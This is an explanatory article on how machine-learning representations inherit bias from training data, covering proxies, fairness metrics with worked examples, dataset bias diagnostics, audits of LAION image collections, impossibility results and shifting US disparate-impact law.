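# Bias Inherited from Training Data: Debiasing Learned Representations and What It Costs in Accuracy

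## What a learned representation is and how it can be unfair

A learned representation, or embedding, is a list of numbers that a machine-learning model computes from an input and uses to make its predictions. The input may be a loan applicant's file, a photograph or a piece of text. The encoder is the part of the model that computes the list. *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (Wan, Zha and colleagues, 2021) describes a deep-learning classifier as an encoder that maps a person's attributes x to a representation z, followed by a second component that maps z to a prediction, for instance that the applicant will repay.

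Training, rather than a person, determines what the numbers in z represent. The procedure compares the model's predictions with the target labels, which are the outcomes recorded in the data, and adjusts the encoder a little at a time to reduce the error. Reducing this error is the only goal of ordinary training, which papers call empirical risk minimization (ERM). If a bank spent decades turning down members of one ethnic group, the labels contain those refusals. A number that separates that group from everyone else then lowers the error, so the encoder learns to compute one. Ethnicity here is a sensitive attribute, which is a characteristic on which the decision should not depend.

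The same thing happens with text. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) describes a study of word2vec, a widely used set of word embeddings trained on Google News articles, which found that "doctor" was closer to "man" than to "woman". This may accurately reflect the articles, but a recruiting tool that uses the embeddings could rank a man above an equally qualified woman for any job whose title is near "man".

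### Why deleting the sensitive column fails

Researchers call deleting the ethnicity column before training fairness through unawareness. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) reject this obvious fix in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because the remaining features contain "redundant encodings" of the deleted attribute.

Suppose the group that the bank turned down lives mostly in a few districts. With the ethnicity column gone, the recorded decisions still differ by ethnicity, and therefore by postcode. An encoder lowers its error by computing a number that is high for those districts and low elsewhere, which roughly reproduces the deleted column. Postcode is then a proxy, a feature from which someone can infer the sensitive attribute. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) treats redlining, the refusal of financial services to whole neighborhoods because of who lives there, as a well-known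 case of the same mechanism. It adds that a redundant encoding can cause harm even if nobody has noticed it.

Proxies can also be combined to reveal more about a person's group than any one of them does alone. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has to look for racial disparities in lending data that do not record race, and *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes the method that the bureau reported using in 2014. The method looks up an applicant's surname and home address in census data and combines the evidence by Bayes' rule, assuming that surname and address are independent. For example, suppose half the people with some surname belong to a group, and members of the group are three times as likely as other people to live in some district. A person with that surname in that district then has a 75% probability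 of belonging to the group, compared with 50% based on the surname alone. An encoder with thirty columns of data has many more proxies to combine.

It is easy to measure how much information about group membership remains after its column is deleted, by training a separate classifier to predict it from the other columns. *iFair* (2018) did this on five datasets with logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, and could still predict group membership fairly well. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) scored the same kind of classifier by AUC, here the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, with 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.93 for sex in a set of US census records, 0.79 for age group in a set of German bank customers, and 0.69 for race in a set of US criminal defendants. The problem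 varies a lot between datasets, so it is worth measuring before assuming it is severe.

Deleting the postcode as well would usually remove legitimate information. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) gives the example of loan defaults, where a US ZIP code correlates with race but also reflects local economic conditions that bear on whether an applicant can repay. Removing the ZIP code therefore reduces predictive power.

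British car insurance is the best-documented real case, and it shows how hard the two are to separate. Insurers told the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, that they neither collect nor use data on ethnicity. *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues at the authority, matched 6.1 million policies by postcode to census areas of 1,000 to 3,000 residents and found that average premiums rise with the share of residents from ethnic minorities. In Luton, where that share is 43%, the difference was almost £300. Adjusting for the claims that insurers expected to pay, age, policy features and whether the area was rural or urban removed most of the difference, leaving £28 on a premium of £627.

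That is reassuring up to a point. The adjustment relies on the insurers' own risk models, although actual claims broadly follow the same pattern, and the analysis is descriptive, so it cannot show what causes the £28. A study of a single motor portfolio, publicized in City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023), found that standard pricing models would charge young members of one minority group more than they would pay if ethnicity had no direct or indirect influence on price. In credit scoring, too, *A Literature Review on Bias in Supervised Machine Learning* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, Charles and colleagues, 2024) cites US research in which more complex models put minority borrowers at a disadvantage, partly by inferring race and partly by predicting individual risk more accurately.

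### What a fair representation is for

Deleting a column that mixes group membership with useful information loses the useful information too. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) proposed instead to learn a representation that discards whatever identifies a person as a member of the protected group and keeps as much as possible of everything else. Its algorithm describes each person by their similarity to a small set of learned prototypes. Researchers still pursue the same aim, but with other algorithms.

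Write S for the sensitive attribute, with values a and b for two groups, and Z for the representation. The first half of the aim then reads:

P(Z = z | S = a) = P(Z = z | S = b) for every value z

This means that the representation Z has the same distribution in both groups. Any decision rule that uses only Z, including one devised later, therefore accepts the same share of each group.

The two halves of this aim conflict, because some of the information that makes a postcode useful for predicting default also makes it useful for guessing ethnicity. An encoder cannot both keep and remove that information.

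*10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two things people want from such a representation. One is fair allocation, where an organization runs a single model, say to choose whom to interview, and wants its decisions to treat the groups fairly. The representation is a means to that end, so the way to check it is to look at the decisions.

The other is a representation that is safe to hand over. Zemel and colleagues described an impartial party who builds the encoder and a vendor who receives only its output and may do anything with it. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes an indifferent vendor, who cares only about accurate predictions, from an adversarial one, who actively tries to discriminate. The encoder has to protect against both. Cerrato and colleagues describe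 a version in which a trusted regulator sees the sensitive attribute and the data user never does. To check whether a representation is safe, a separate classifier, called a probe, is trained to recover the sensitive attribute from it. Whatever the probe can still recover is leakage, which can't be checked by looking at one model's decisions.

A representation can support fair decisions without hiding a protected attribute such as ethnicity. Suppose it describes each person with fifty numbers, of which forty-nine are harmless and the last is an exact copy of ethnicity. A model that gives the last number zero weight makes fair decisions, but anyone who buys the representation can read ethnicity directly from it. Hiding the attribute is much harder than supporting fair decisions, and Chouldechova and Roth point out that a downstream user with a more powerful model than the one used to hide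 the attribute may be able to recover it.

### Measuring fairness: two groups of 100

Three measures are used most often to assess the fairness of decisions, as opposed to representations. Hardt and colleagues give formulas for all three. Let Y be the target label, where 1 is the favorable outcome (for example, the applicant repays), and let Ŷ be the model's decision, where 1 is acceptance.

Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates. The demographic parity gap is the distance from that:

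|P(Ŷ = 1 | S = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = b)|

Equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates, so that people who would in fact repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = b)

Equalized odds adds the same condition for people with Y = 0, which makes the false-positive rates equal as well:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = b) for y = 0 and y = 1

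Now take 200 applicants, half in group A and half in group B. "Qualified" means that the recorded label is 1.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 40 | 20 |
| Accepted | 38 | 17 |
| Accepted and qualified | 32 | 12 |
| Accepted but not qualified | 6 | 5 |
| Acceptance rate | 38% | 17% |
| True-positive rate | 32/40 = 80% | 12/20 = 60% |
| False-positive rate | 6/60 = 10% | 5/80 = 6.25% |
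| Accuracy | 86% | 87% |

The demographic parity gap is 38 − 17 = 21 points. The model fails equal opportunity because the true-positive rates differ by 20 points. It fails both conditions of equalized odds because the false-positive rates also differ, by 3.75 points. To get a single figure for equalized odds, one can add the two differences, as Madras and colleagues do, which gives 23.75 points here.

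The last row of the table shows that accuracy is slightly higher in group B, even though the model rejects qualified members of that group twice as often. Most of group B is unqualified, and correctly rejecting those people raises accuracy a lot. Accuracy is one measure of utility, which is how well the representation serves its intended task. The other common measures are AUC, now applied to the target label, and average precision, which is higher when the model ranks true positives near the top. None of the three shows how errors are distributed between the groups.

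A perfect model would accept exactly the qualified people, 40 from group A and 20 from group B. Its true-positive rate would be 100% and its false-positive rate zero in both groups, so it would satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds. Its demographic parity gap would still be 20 points, because a model that makes no mistakes exactly reproduces the base-rate gap, which is the difference between the groups in the share of people with a positive label. Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in demographic parity.

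They also object that a lender could achieve parity without helping anyone who is qualified. With the same numbers, accepting 21 more people from group B, all of them unqualified, would bring the gap to zero.

The perfect model in this example has a nonzero parity gap. Any rule that uses only a fully group-blind representation, as Zemel aims for, has a gap of zero, so it must be less accurate than the perfect model. Whether that is a real loss depends on how far the labels can be trusted, because equal opportunity and equalized odds both rely on the data's record of who is qualified.

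Papers define equal opportunity differently, which can mislead readers. Hardt and colleagues define it on people with Y = 1, whereas Madras and colleagues treat Y = 0 as the favorable outcome and define it on people with Y = 0. Applying the second definition to the table without relabeling the outcomes means comparing false-positive rates, which gives a gap of 3.75 points instead of the 20 points under the first definition.

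### The datasets

Five datasets are common in debiasing research, and all have flaws that affect comparisons between methods. The base rates for the first three come from Ceccon and colleagues.

- Adult holds US census records; the target label is an income above $50,000 and the usual sensitive attribute is sex, with 31% of men and 11% of women above the line.
- COMPAS holds records of US criminal defendants, named after the risk-scoring software that courts used on them; the label is whether the person reoffended and the sensitive attribute is race, with 61% of white and 48% of Black defendants recorded as not reoffending.
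- German Credit describes 1,000 bank customers as good or bad credit risks, with age as the sensitive attribute: 73% of those over 25 count as good risks, against 58% of those aged 25 or under.
- CelebA is a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces with 40 yes-or-no labels each; researchers pick one label, such as blond hair or smiling, as the target and use sex as the sensitive attribute, so the base rates depend on the choice.
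- Bias in Bios contains roughly 400,000 short biographies from the web, with the person's occupation as the target label and gender as the sensitive attribute, and its base rates differ from one occupation to the next.

The base-rate gap in Adult is 20 points, the same as in the example of the 200 applicants, so a perfect predictor of income would also have a demographic parity gap of 20 points.

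## Finding out how the training data is biased

The 20-point base-rate gap between men and women in the Adult dataset, whose records come from the 1994 US census, may reflect a real difference in incomes. A gap of the same size in hospital or police records could come from labels that are wrong more often for one group, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone. Jones and Glocker (2025) point out in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that for any dataset, someone can construct opposing accounts of how it arose that fit the data equally well. Diagnosing bias therefore requires both measurements and some knowledge of who collected the data and how. The diagnosis should come before any repair, because removing group information from a representation helps against only some kinds of bias.

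The measurements also require data on each person's group, which many organizations do not have. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) attributes this to the GDPR, the EU privacy law that restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The EU AI Act makes an exception where such data are strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, but it is still unclear how the two laws fit together.

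### Five things to check

Coverage is the easiest to check. If a group has too few people in the data, ordinary training has little reason to get them right, because it minimizes the average error over everyone. As *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) works out, a group's pull on the model is proportional to its share of the examples. Its case is the automatic scoring of answers by students who are still learning English. The high scorers among them wrote less than 1% of all answers, so a model that marks every one of them down barely raises its average error. Ceccon and colleagues measure coverage by the representation difference, where a is the advantaged group and b the disadvantaged one:

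RD = P(S = a) − P(S = b)

Counting the people in each group can miss poor coverage that arises later, during feature preparation. *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) applied a rule that keeps only features present in at least 2% of people. The largest group kept 93.5% of its features on average, and the smallest kept 70.8%.

The difference in base rates is one group's rate of favorable labels minus the other's. If the favorable label is more common in one group, group membership helps to predict it, and the encoder will tend to compute group membership even if every label is correct. Jones and Glocker give the example of a disease that is more common among patients of one race because those patients have had worse access to healthcare. The labels are correct, but a model that relies on race will make errors in a hospital whose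 patients have had equal access.

Proxies are measured by the AUC of a classifier that predicts the sensitive attribute from the other features. Ceccon and colleagues call this sAUC, and it is the figure already given for Adult, German Credit and COMPAS. With images, the whole picture can act as a proxy. Jones and Glocker could predict a patient's sex with an AUC of at least 0.98 from chest X-rays, but only 0.64 from photographs of the back of the eye.

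Label bias is harder to detect, because the labels being checked are the only available record of the truth. In one of Jones and Glocker's examples, a language model produces disease labels from radiology reports and makes more errors on reports in one language than in another. Like the bank's refusals, such errors lead the encoder to distinguish the groups. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied models that mark which pixels of an image belong to an object. They found that biased labels made the groups easier to separate in the encoder's features.

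Ceccon and colleagues estimate label bias by training an ordinary model and looking at how well it ranks people. Let AUC(a) be the AUC within group a, and let xAUC(a, b) be the chance that the model ranks a random positive case from group a above a random negative case from group b. The separation difference is then

SD = ½ [xAUC(a, b) − xAUC(b, a) + AUC(a) − AUC(b)]

Wrong labels blur the line between positive and negative cases in the disadvantaged group, which should raise SD.

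The last thing to check is whether the same condition looks different in different groups. Jones and Glocker describe clinics that refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease, so the same label covers early disease in one place and late disease in another. The encoder then needs different features for each group, and enough examples of each group to learn them. One way to test for this is to compare the representations of people who have the same label but belong to different groups. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, use the total variation distance, which is the largest value over all regions R of

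|P(Z in R | Y = y, S = a) − P(Z in R | Y = y, S = b)|

The distance between the two groups' distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Estimates tend to be too high for small groups. A large distance can also mean only that group membership is visible in the image, so someone who knows the field has to look at what differs.

### Adding bias on purpose

These measurements show which biases are present, but not how much harm each one does. Ceccon and colleagues tested this by adding bias to datasets themselves. They used Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, along with records of violent crime in US communities (Crime), US census survey data used to predict employment (Folktables), chest X-rays (NIH) and photographs of skin conditions (Fitzpatrick17k). They changed only each dataset's training and tuning data, not its test data.

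They created underrepresentation by deleting 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group. They created label bias by flipping 20%, 80% or all of that group's favorable labels to unfavorable ones. In the medical datasets, the favorable label is the presence of disease, since it leads to treatment. They weakened the proxies by removing the features most correlated with the sensitive attribute, one at a time.

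The table gives the equal opportunity gap in percentage points, averaged over ten runs, for logistic regression on the tabular data and neural networks on the images.

| Dataset (attribute) | No added bias | Whole group deleted | 20% of labels flipped | All labels flipped | sAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (sex) | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Adult (marital status) | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
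| Crime (race) | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Adult (sex) | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin type) | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |
| German Credit (age) | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS (race) | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Folktables (race) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |

Deleting the whole group widened the gap significantly in only two of the eight cases, NIH and Adult by sex. In Adult, the gap was still 9 points after 80% of the women were deleted, so nearly all the increase came from deleting the last 20%. Flipping the labels of one in five high-earning women did as much harm as deleting every woman. In NIH, flipping all the labels reduced the share of sick women the model detected from 44% to 3%.

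The sAUC column explains much of the pattern. Suppose that in both groups, 90% of people with a certain file deserve the favorable label. Group B makes up 20% of the people with that file, and biased recording halves its share of favorable labels to 45%. A model that can't tell the groups apart predicts the average for everyone, 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 45% = 81%, and accepts them all. A model with strong proxies predicts 90% for group A and 45% for group B, so it rejects the people in group B. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies from Adult, flipped labels widened the gap less.

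Jones and Glocker found the same in medical images. They mislabeled a quarter of the sick people in one group as healthy. They saw no statistically significant loss of accuracy where the AUC for predicting the group was below 0.9. Above 0.9, the losses grew with the AUC and fell mostly on the mislabeled group.

Removing people's records from the training data, on the other hand, doesn't introduce false information. If a given record predicts the same outcome in both groups, a model trained only on group A will still be accurate for group B.

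Although weak proxies limit the gap between groups, they do less to limit the errors within each group. On COMPAS, the gap ended at 15 points, slightly smaller than at the start, because the true-positive rate (the share of people who did not reoffend whom the model recognized) fell in both groups, from 85% to 22% for white defendants and from 68% to 7% for Black defendants. Another type of model, a support vector classifier, had a gap of zero because it recognized none of the people who did not reoffend in either group.

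Some of the null results are weak evidence. The German Credit test set has about 100 people, of whom roughly 11 are young customers with a good-risk label, and the gap with no added bias has a standard deviation of 13 points between runs. Ceccon and colleagues also conclude that when labels are even mildly biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of training. With 20% of labels flipped, doing so gave a smaller gap in six of the eight cases, but the difference was larger than its standard deviation only for marital status in Adult. The test sets are random samples of the original data, so they contain whatever bias it already had, and the experiment measures the effect of adding more.

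The paper warns against using its results to justify neglecting inclusion. It recommends prioritizing testing over training when well-labeled data from disadvantaged groups is scarce, which seems right given how noisy the small test sets are.

### A profile of one dataset

Ceccon and colleagues combine RD, SD and sAUC into a Data Bias Profile, which they want dataset publishers to include in their documentation. In the Adult dataset, with marital status as the sensitive attribute, married people are 48% of the data, so RD is 0.48 − 0.52 = −0.04 and coverage is not a concern. The sAUC of 0.99 means that the other columns predict marital status almost perfectly. SD is also high, which suggests label bias. The base-rate gap is 38 points, and an ordinary logistic regression nearly reproduces it, with a demographic parity gap of 37 points.

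Given this profile, adding more unmarried people to the data is unlikely to help, but weakening the proxies might. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the feature most correlated with marital status, unfairness dropped sharply. Doing the same with Folktables, whose profile shows weak proxies and little label bias, changed almost nothing.

SD is the least reliable of the three numbers, and it can rise even when every label is correct. Suppose the labels in Adult are all correct and married people earn more. A sound model will give married people higher scores, so it will easily rank a married high earner above an unmarried low earner but struggle to rank an unmarried high earner above a married low earner, which raises SD. In COMPAS, by contrast, SD barely changed even when the researchers flipped labels. Ceccon and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to distinguish corrupted data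 from data that accurately record a difference between groups, and they offer no thresholds, so the profile is useful only for comparing datasets.

A high SD is best treated as a reason to inspect the labels. Parikh and colleagues do this with confident learning. They split the data into parts, train a model on all but one part, and use it to predict the labels in the part left out. They repeat this until every example has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it, then flag each label that differs from a confident prediction. If the flagged labels are concentrated in one group and mostly appear wrong in the same direction, label bias is a likely explanation.

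Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, estimate instead how much each training example j contributes to the model's error on a test example k:

influence of j on k ≈ −∇L(k) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(j)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the error on an example, the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises that error fastest, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. A positive score means that giving example j more weight would increase the error on k. The researchers relabeled 20% of the handwritten nines in a training set as fours. A threshold on the score caught almost 90% of the mislabeled nines while flagging 0.4% of the correctly labeled digits. The evidence was weaker on chest X-rays, where mislabeled images only tended to have higher scores.

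Both methods can fail where label bias is worst. If most labels in a group are wrong in the same way, the model learns the wrong rule and its predictions match those labels. If the test labels contain the same errors, a wrong training label appears to improve the model.

### Where thin coverage does harm

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known evidence that it matters how well training data covers different groups. It found that commercial programs that infer gender from a photograph made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The study tested finished products, so it could not separate the effect of thin coverage from other causes.

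Alloula and colleagues trained models on sets of a fixed size, varying a group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. On one set of chest X-rays, a model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not it had trained on any. On a set of skin images from several sources, a model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none of them. The total variation distance predicted which groups would benefit from more data. Three common explanations did not: a small share of the original training set, low accuracy at the start, and an imbalance between positive and negative labels.

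There is also a theorem behind this. Take two classifiers that use the same fixed representation and whose training sets differ only in the groups' shares. Then for each group

|change in the group's accuracy| ≤ 2 × TV + |change in overall accuracy|

If TV is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing a group's share of the training data can change that group's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. The theorem gives only an upper limit, but the correlation between TV and sensitivity to coverage also held when the whole model was retrained.

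A group needs its own training examples mainly when the same label looks different in that group, which fits the results of Ceccon and colleagues. This also affects what data to collect. In two large radiology models, Alloula and colleagues found that balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by scan type raised average accuracy across groups by about 3 points. They caution that their groupings were coarse, so a null result for white versus non-white patients does not show that ethnicity is irrelevant.

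### Auditing images that have no group labels

LAION-400M is a public collection of 400 million captioned images from the web. Researchers have used it to train versions of CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common space so that matching pairs lie close together. The dataset does not record the gender or race of the people in the images, so Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues had to infer both in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025).

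An object detector drew 276.8 million boxes around people. The team dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. Three vision-language models then labeled a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The team took 100,000 boxes for which the models' labels largely matched, trained a smaller classifier on most of them and used it to label the rest of the boxes. For race, the team followed a similar procedure but first used words in the captions to find candidates for each of seven categories.

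The gender classifier was right on 97.2% of held-out boxes, but those were clear cases on which the larger models had agreed. On two datasets with human labels, it scored 95% and 90%. The race labels are much less certain. On a sample of 648 images, the classifier and human annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.65 with each other. The classifier is therefore about as reliable as a human annotator, but people often disagree about race. All these labels describe how someone looks to others, not how they identify.

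An audit of a larger collection, LAION-5B, shows how much the choice of labeling program matters. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled about a million links, found 79,902 usable faces and labeled them with two standard programs. One program put the share of men at 57 to 61% and the other at more than 70%. Sampling error was at most about half a percentage point, so the labeling was by far the larger source of uncertainty. Under both sets of labels, men, white people and people aged 20 to 39 were overrepresented, angry faces were disproportionately male, and happy faces were disproportionately female.

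In LAION-400M, 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. Girrbach and colleagues also searched the captions for 63 words related to crime. Men appeared with these words 57% more often than expected from their share of the data, people the classifier labeled Black 51% more often, and people it labeled Middle Eastern 206% more often. White and East Asian people appeared with them 22% less often.

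### From the data to the model

Girrbach and colleagues then tested how well such counts predict the gender bias of trained models. They took 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the captions containing it, kept the images that showed only women or only men, and computed the share that showed women. For CLIP, they measured how much closer the word's embedding was to images of women than to images of men. For Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, they produced 100 pictures per word and counted the women.

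A linear fit predicting the bias in the model from the share in the data explained 57 to 71% of the variation between words for CLIP, depending on the test images, and 63 to 64% for two versions of Stable Diffusion. The fit was worse with a different word list with more adjectives. The Stable Diffusion result also relies on the assumption that LAION-400M resembles the subsets of LAION-5B used to train those versions.

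The 60 to 70% figure describes how well the line fits, not how much of the models' bias comes from the data. The fit also cannot show how strong a model's bias is compared with that of its data. Suppose women appear in 40% of the training images for one word and 60% for another, and the model generates women 20% and 80% of the time for those words. A straight line fits these numbers perfectly, even though the model has tripled the difference.

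Girrbach and colleagues did not retrain CLIP on rebalanced data to check whether the bias changes as predicted, so their results can't establish cause. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few images of people who are not white had captions containing the words they studied.

Several things could account for the remaining 30 to 40%. A word may pick up a gender association indirectly, from other words that often appear beside it. The relationship may be curved, although curved fits explained only one to three points more. Errors in the automatic labels would also weaken the fit. The model may also add bias of its own.

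That last possibility, in which the model's outputs are more skewed than its training data, is called bias amplification. Many claims of amplification use the wrong baseline. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing generated images with real-world statistics cannot show whether a model amplified the bias in its data or merely copied it. The paper also describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared Stable Diffusion's outputs with its training data. The training captions were detailed, while the test prompts were short and gender-neutral, so the two did not refer to comparable sets of images. Accounting for this mismatch removed much of the apparent amplification, but not all of it.

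Roos and colleagues found that bias amplification also depends on how someone runs the model. The image generators they tested start from random noise and remove it in steps, and the user can set the number of steps and how strictly the image follows the prompt. On a set of digits with colored backgrounds, the same trained model's images were less biased than its training data when it followed the prompt loosely and more biased when it followed the prompt strictly. When they asked Stable Diffusion for a portrait of a lawyer, the share of images that matched the gender stereotype ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of steps. An audit of an image generator should therefore report these settings with its results.

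## Deciding on a fairness standard and whether to change the representation

After measuring the bias in a dataset, a project still has to decide what counts as a fair result. Most projects choose between demographic parity and equalized odds, which belong to two families of standards that *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) calls independence and separation. Demographic parity is a form of independence, which compares the predictions for whole groups and can be checked without labels. Equalized odds is a form of separation, which compares people who have the same label, so the check is only as reliable as the labels.

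### How far to trust the labels

In the earlier example of 200 applicants, 40 people in group A and 20 in group B have a positive label. If group B really has 40 qualified people too, and whoever recorded the outcomes missed half of them, then a model that accepts exactly the people with a positive label satisfies equalized odds but turns away half the qualified people in group B. The problem would show up as a demographic parity gap of 20 points. If the labels are correct, the same gap reflects a real difference, and closing it means rejecting qualified people in group A or accepting unqualified people in group B.

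Hardt and colleagues prefer equalized odds because a perfectly accurate model satisfies it, but this argument works only if the labels are right. Zemel and colleagues aim for parity, which is justified only if the base-rate gap is an artifact of how the data arose or if equal acceptance is worth having even when the gap is real. Data alone can't establish either claim. Jones and Glocker point out that every measure of bias involves an ethical judgment about which causes of a difference between groups are fair. Parity can also disadvantage individuals, since equalizing acceptance rates may require treating similar people differently according to their group.

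*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) suggests that courts may have more reason to equalize error rates, and employers to equalize selection rates. The suggestion about courts is debatable because error rates are measured against labels, and crime data are among the less trustworthy labels. Ceccon and colleagues note that police tend to concentrate on poorer neighborhoods, which biases the records against Black Americans.

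Criminal justice also produced the best-known dispute over standards. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that COMPAS labeled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the developer, replied that among defendants with the same score, the same fraction reoffended in both groups. ProPublica was using separation as its standard. Northpointe was using a third standard, sufficiency, which requires people who receive the same prediction to have the same rate of actual outcomes in every group. The model for the 200 applicants also fails sufficiency, because 84% of the people it accepts from group A are qualified, compared with 71% of those from group B.

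### Why a useful prediction cannot meet both standards

Suppose a model satisfies equalized odds, with the same true-positive rate t and the same false-positive rate f in both groups. Let p_a and p_b be the base rates. The model accepts a share p_a·t + (1 − p_a)·f of group a, and p_b·t + (1 − p_b)·f of group b. Subtracting one from the other gives

gap in acceptance rates = (p_a − p_b) × (t − f)

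If the base rates differ, this gap is zero only when t = f. The model then accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so its decisions carry no information about who is qualified. For example, with base rates of 40% and 20%, a model with t = 80% and f = 10% accepts 38% of one group and 24% of the other. The gap of 14 percentage points is the difference in base rates (20 points) multiplied by the difference between t and f (70 points).

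Matsui Smola and Smola extend this to representations. The same algebra applies when "the model accepts this person" is replaced with "this person's representation falls in region R". If the representation has the same distribution in both groups, both overall and among people with the same label, then it must have the same distribution for qualified and unqualified people, so it can't predict the label at all.

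The paper presents this as proof that fair feature learning is impossible, but the proof assumes a representation must satisfy both independence and separation, and Zemel and colleagues asked only for independence. A representation that satisfies independence alone can predict well. Suppose 40 of 100 people in group A are qualified, and 20 of 100 in group B. A rule that accepts 30 qualified people from group A, and all 20 qualified people plus 10 unqualified people from group B, has equal acceptance rates and makes the correct decision for 90% of each group. It violates separation because its true-positive rates are 75% in group A and 100% in group B.

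More useful in practice is the paper's limit for decisions that only approximate the two standards. In either group,

parity gap + larger of the two equalized odds gaps ≥ |p_a − p_b| × |t − f|

where the equalized odds gaps are the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates. With the same base rates, a model whose true-positive rate is 70 points above its false-positive rate in one of the groups must have gaps that add up to at least 14 points. The original model for the 200 applicants has gaps of 21 and 20 points, a total of 41, so the limit alone does not rule out a much fairer model that separates qualified from unqualified people equally well.

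Matsui Smola and Smola also trained three kinds of fair encoder on Adult, COMPAS and census income data from California. Most of the encoders kept much less predictive information than the limit allows at their level of unfairness. Rules that adjusted the predictions afterwards, with a separate cutoff for each group, came close to the limit until they reached the most information that exact separation permits.

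The paper takes its title from a theorem that holds even when base rates are equal. If the data of two groups differ in any way, satisfying a finite list of criteria cannot guarantee that the groups will be equal on every other criterion. For example, an organization could equalize the share of each group that scores above 0.5, and someone who later moved the cutoff to 0.7 could still find a gap. The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts any difference between group averages as a violation, including differences that harm nobody. It matters most for a representation that other people will use, because passing a few fairness tests guarantees nothing about untested cutoffs and tasks.

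### Legal standards

The US four-fifths rule comes close to demographic parity. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If the 200 applicants had applied for jobs, the acceptance rates of 38% and 17% would give a ratio of 17/38, or 45%, which is below the threshold. The employer would have to accept 31 people from group B to pass.

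The perfect model also fails, because it accepts 40% and 20% of the two groups, a ratio of 50%. The model that satisfies equalized odds fails too, with rates of 38% and 24% and a ratio of 63%. The rule also uses a ratio, whereas research papers usually report a difference. Acceptance rates of 5% and 3% give a demographic parity gap of only 2 points but a ratio of 60%.

The four-fifths rule is a way of spotting disparate impact, where a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. A hiring method that fails the rule is not automatically illegal. Under Title VII, the US law against employment discrimination, an employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

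Federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact since 2025. That December, the Justice Department removed it from the rules for organizations that receive federal money (National Law Review, *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations*, 2025). In June 2026, the department announced an opinion that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule (TrustList, *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*).

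Title VII has not changed. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims, and that a growing number of states and cities require bias audits of automated hiring tools. The four-fifths ratio is still worth calculating as a warning sign for US employers, even though the EEOC will no longer enforce it.

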